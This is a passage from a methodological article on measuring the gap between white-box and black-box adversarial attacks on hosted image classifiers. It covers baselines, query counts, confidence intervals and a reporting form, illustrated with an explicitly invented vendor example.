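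Several checks can reveal a weak baseline. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether success rises, and starting from at least ten random points. They also advise against running several nearly identical attacks, which tend to fail on the same images. For untargeted attacks, aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes finds errors that lowering the correct label's score misses.

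White-box and black-box attacks don't need the same number of steps. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on small or large images generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Each attack should run until its success rate levels off or it reaches a limit that a real attacker would face.

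Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a closed service, so they need a stand-in for the baseline, such as the success rate on a replica or an extracted copy, or an assumed rate of 100%. The report should name the stand-in wherever it gives the gap, so that readers don't mistake an assumption for a measurement. For example, it could say "at most 41 points, assuming white-box attacks always succeed".

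A vendor has reason to know the white-box rate even if it expects only black-box attacks because nobody outside will ever have the weights. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a network's weights do poorly on both, since replacing them means training a new model and attackers can use the service's answers to train a partial copy.

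### An invented example

Suppose a vendor tests its own hosted classifier, so it can run both white-box and black-box attacks. It uses 1,000 pictures and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and it counts any wrong label as a success. The classifier labels 950 of the pictures correctly before the attack. Of these, the white-box attack fools it on 931, the black-box attack on 560 within 1,000 queries, and a single pattern of random noise on 95.

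$$W = \frac{931}{950} = 98.0\% \qquad B = \frac{560}{950} = 58.9\% \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{95}{950} = 10.0\%$$

$$\text{gap} = \frac{931 - 560}{950} = 39.1 \text{ points} \qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{560}{931} = 60.2\%$$

The black-box attack succeeds about three fifths as often as the white-box attack. Its success rate is 48.9 percentage points higher than that of noise, so most of its success comes from its method.

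The next table shows what the vendor would have reported if a control had been missing. The weak baseline is a single-step attack that fools the classifier on 589 pictures.

| How the vendor reports the test | White-box rate | Black-box rate | Gap (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all controls | 98.0% | 58.9% | 39.1 | 60.2% |
| Counting the 50 original errors as successes | 98.1% | 61.0% | 37.1 | 62.2% |
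| With the weak baseline | 62.0% | 58.9% | 3.1 | 95.1% |
| With no baseline | at most 100% | 58.9% | at most 41.1 | at least 58.9% |

The weak baseline would mislead the vendor most. The vendor would see a gap of 3.1 points and conclude that hiding the weights is almost useless. It would also think that the classifier resists white-box attacks on 38% of pictures, when the true figure is 2%.

Ignoring the original errors changes little here because the classifier is 95% accurate. On the much less accurate ImageNet classifier that Croce and Hein attacked, ignoring such errors raised the retained share from 46% to 73%.

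Lacking a baseline is also fairly harmless here because the real white-box rate is close to the assumed 100%. For a defended classifier with a white-box rate of 62%, the same black-box result would still give an upper limit of 41 points on the gap, although the real gap would be only 3 points.

Without the noise control, readers could misinterpret the other numbers in the table. If noise had fooled the classifier on 475 pictures instead of 95, the black-box attack's success rate would have been only 9 percentage points higher than that of noise. The vendor's main problem would then be that ordinary noise fools its classifier, which hiding the weights doesn't prevent.

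### Success over queries and over budgets

A single success rate applies to only one query limit and one perturbation budget. The vendor can get the results for smaller query limits from the same run by recording how many queries each successful attack needed.

| Query limit | Pictures fooled | Black-box rate | Gap (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 152 | 16.0% | 82.0 | 16.3% |
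| 250 | 285 | 30.0% | 68.0 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 437 | 46.0% | 52.0 | 46.9% |
| 1,000 | 560 | 58.9% | 39.1 | 60.2% |

The attack fooled the classifier on another 123 pictures between 500 and 1,000 queries, so its success rate had not levelled off. The 39.1-point gap therefore applies to an attacker who stops at 1,000 queries, and more queries would narrow it. The vendor can also use the curve to estimate how much a rate limit would help.

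A transfer attack sends no queries while building the adversarial image, so researchers can report its computing time instead of a query count. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting computing time for query attacks too.

A curve over budgets usually takes more work, because the vendor has to repeat both attacks and the noise control at each budget.

| Budget | White-box rate | Black-box rate | Noise | Gap (points) | Retained share |
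|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 70.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 62.0 | 11.4% |
| 4/255 | 92.0% | 26.0% | 4.0% | 66.0 | 28.3% |
| 8/255 | 98.0% | 58.9% | 10.0% | 39.1 | 60.2% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 12.0 | 88.0% |

In this invented example, the gap grows and then shrinks as the budget increases, while the retained share rises throughout. The gap has to be small at both ends of the budget range, because neither attack can do much with a tiny budget and both succeed with a huge one. A vendor would report a gap of 66 points if it tested only at 4/255, but 12 points if it tested only at 16/255.

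Minimum-norm attacks, such as those that Scionis and colleagues combine, avoid this extra work for the white-box curve. Many label-only attacks can avoid it for the black-box curve, because they also work by shrinking the change to the image.

The curve also helps check the attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending it to larger budgets until the white-box attack succeeds every time. Such a point must exist because an attacker with an L-infinity budget of half the brightness range can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on that.

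### Counting queries

Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only. This average leaves out the queries from failed attacks and depends heavily on the query limit.

In the invented example, the successful attacks would average about 320 queries under the 1,000-query limit, assuming they are spread evenly within each range of the query table. If the vendor had stopped every attack at 250 queries, the average would be about 110. The attack would look about three times as efficient, but only because the average would leave out the images that need more than 250 queries.

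Wu and colleagues' test of SimBA shows why an average query count over successes alone can be misleading. The attack succeeded on about 5% of pictures, and most of the others used up all 1,000 queries. Suppose it succeeded on 50 of 1,000 pictures after an average of 300 queries each, and every failure used all 1,000. The total would be 965,000 queries, or 19,300 per success. At Wu and colleagues' price of $1 per 1,000 queries, each success would cost $19.30, not the $0.30 implied by the average over successes.

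Dividing all queries by the number of successes gives a fairer figure, about 1,020 queries per success in the vendor's test. The median number of queries over all pictures is also useful if the evaluator treats each failure as needing more than the limit. In this test, the median lies between 500 and 1,000 because the attack passes 50% success in that range. If an attack succeeds on fewer than half of the pictures, the median is reported as "more than 1,000".

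Some queries are more likely than others to arouse suspicion. With a filter for banned pictures, these are mainly the uploads that the filter catches. Suppose a site suspends an account after 20 caught uploads. An attack that needs 10 caught uploads and 500 accepted ones would work from one account, while an attack that needs 60 caught and 10 accepted would not, despite using far fewer queries in total. The evaluator should count the caught queries separately and, where they matter, plot a second curve showing the success rate against the number of caught queries.

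### Uncertainty

A success rate from a sample of pictures needs an interval. For $k$ successes among $n$ pictures, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Liu and colleagues' targeted test on Clarifai had 18 successes in 100 pictures, which gives an interval of about 12% to 27%. The formula also works at the extremes. An attack that fails on all 100 pictures could still have a true success rate of up to 3.7%. The black-box rate of 58.9% in the vendor's test has an interval of 55.8% to 62.0%.

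Comparing two attacks on the same pictures calls for a paired method, which looks at the pictures where only one of them succeeded. Suppose that the vendor's results overlap as follows:

| | Black-box succeeds | Black-box fails |
|---|---|---|
| White-box succeeds | 548 | 383 |
| White-box fails | 12 | 7 |

With $b = 383$ pictures that only the white-box attack got and $c = 12$ that only the black-box attack got, the gap is $(b - c)/n$ and its standard error is

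$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 1.7 points, so the 95% interval for the gap is 35.8 to 42.3 points.

Because a white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, the 12 pictures in the bottom left cell belong in the baseline too. Adding them raises the baseline to 943 pictures, or 99.3%, and the gap to 40.3 points. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to study such pictures to find out why the white-box attack failed on them. A large number of pictures in that cell would be a sign of masked gradients, even if the overall gap were positive.

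Pairing matters most when two attacks have similar success rates. For example, one attack might fool a classifier on 70 of 100 pictures and another on 60 of the same 100. If only the first attack succeeds on 12 pictures and only the second succeeds on 2, two equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time. If those counts are 25 and 15, the success rates are unchanged, but the probability rises to about 15%. McNemar's test calculates this probability by treating each picture on which only one attack succeeds as a fair coin toss.

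These intervals cover only the variation that comes from which pictures were sampled. They assume that the pictures are independent, so five altered versions of 200 photographs don't count as 1,000 pictures. They also don't cover a change of model during the test or the attack's random choices. The evaluator can check the effect of those choices by repeating the attack with different random seeds.

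### What existing guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues give the most detailed advice. They ask for a precise threat model, accuracy without an attack, a curve over budgets, several kinds of attack, results for each image and a full list of attack settings. But they wrote for researchers who test defences with full access, and they use black-box attacks mainly to check the white-box result. They don't ask for the gap between the two or for the date and version of a service, and their checklist has no entry for confidence intervals. They warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

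Vassilev and colleagues provide common terms for access and attacks, which NIST offers as voluntary guidance. They complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods, and they call for standard benchmarks. They also want researchers to try to break their own defences and to measure accuracy and robustness together. Their taxonomy defines a black-box attack but doesn't set out how to report its results against a white-box baseline.

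IEEE also has a formal standard for hosted classifiers, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023). It specifies tests and indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, and a framework for assessing a service in various settings. Testing for both is consistent with the case for a noise control. The standard's published scope doesn't mention a white-box baseline, but the scope is only two sentences long, so the full standard may still include one.

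The advice closest to black-box practice comes from researchers who compare attacks with each other. Suya and colleagues recommend giving competing attacks the same knowledge, running them until success levels off, and including hard cases such as targeted attacks, small budgets and defended models. Wang and colleagues ask for the exact model weights, images saved as ordinary image files, and the amount of computation used. These recommendations help rank black-box attacks but don't include a white-box attack on the target.

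### A reporting form

The form below combines these recommendations with the entries needed to report the gap. Its middle column continues the invented example. For a closed service, the evaluator enters the stand-in as the baseline and reports the gap as a limit.

| Item | Invented example | Your test |
|---|---|---|
| Target, version and dates | Vendor's own classifier, version 4, 1–3 June | |
| What the attacker sees | Scores for all labels | |
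| Prior knowledge | The list of labels | |
| Surrogates and their overlap with the target | None used | |
| Goal and rule for success | Any wrong top label | |
| Norm, budget and picture size | L-infinity, 8/255, 500 by 375 pixels | |
| Where the attack changes the picture | In the uploaded PNG file, before resizing | |
| Query limit and computing time | 1,000 per picture; 12 hours in total | |
| Pictures right before the attack | 950 of 1,000 | |
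| Noise control, with patterns per picture | 95 of 950 (10.0%), one pattern | |
| White-box baseline or named stand-in | Target's own gradients: 931 of 950 (98.0%; interval 96.9–98.7%) | |
| Black-box result | 560 of 950 (58.9%; interval 55.8–62.0%) | |
| Gap | 39.1 points (interval 35.8–42.3) | |
| Retained share | 60.2% | |
| Pictures only one attack fooled | White-box 383, black-box 12 | |
| Black-box rate at 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries | 16.0%, 30.0%, 46.0%, 58.9% | |
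| White-box rate at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 | 70.0%, 92.0%, 98.0%, 100% | |
| Black-box rate at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 | 8.0%, 26.0%, 58.9%, 88.0% | |
| All queries divided by successes | About 1,020 | |
| Queries that a filter caught | Not applicable | |
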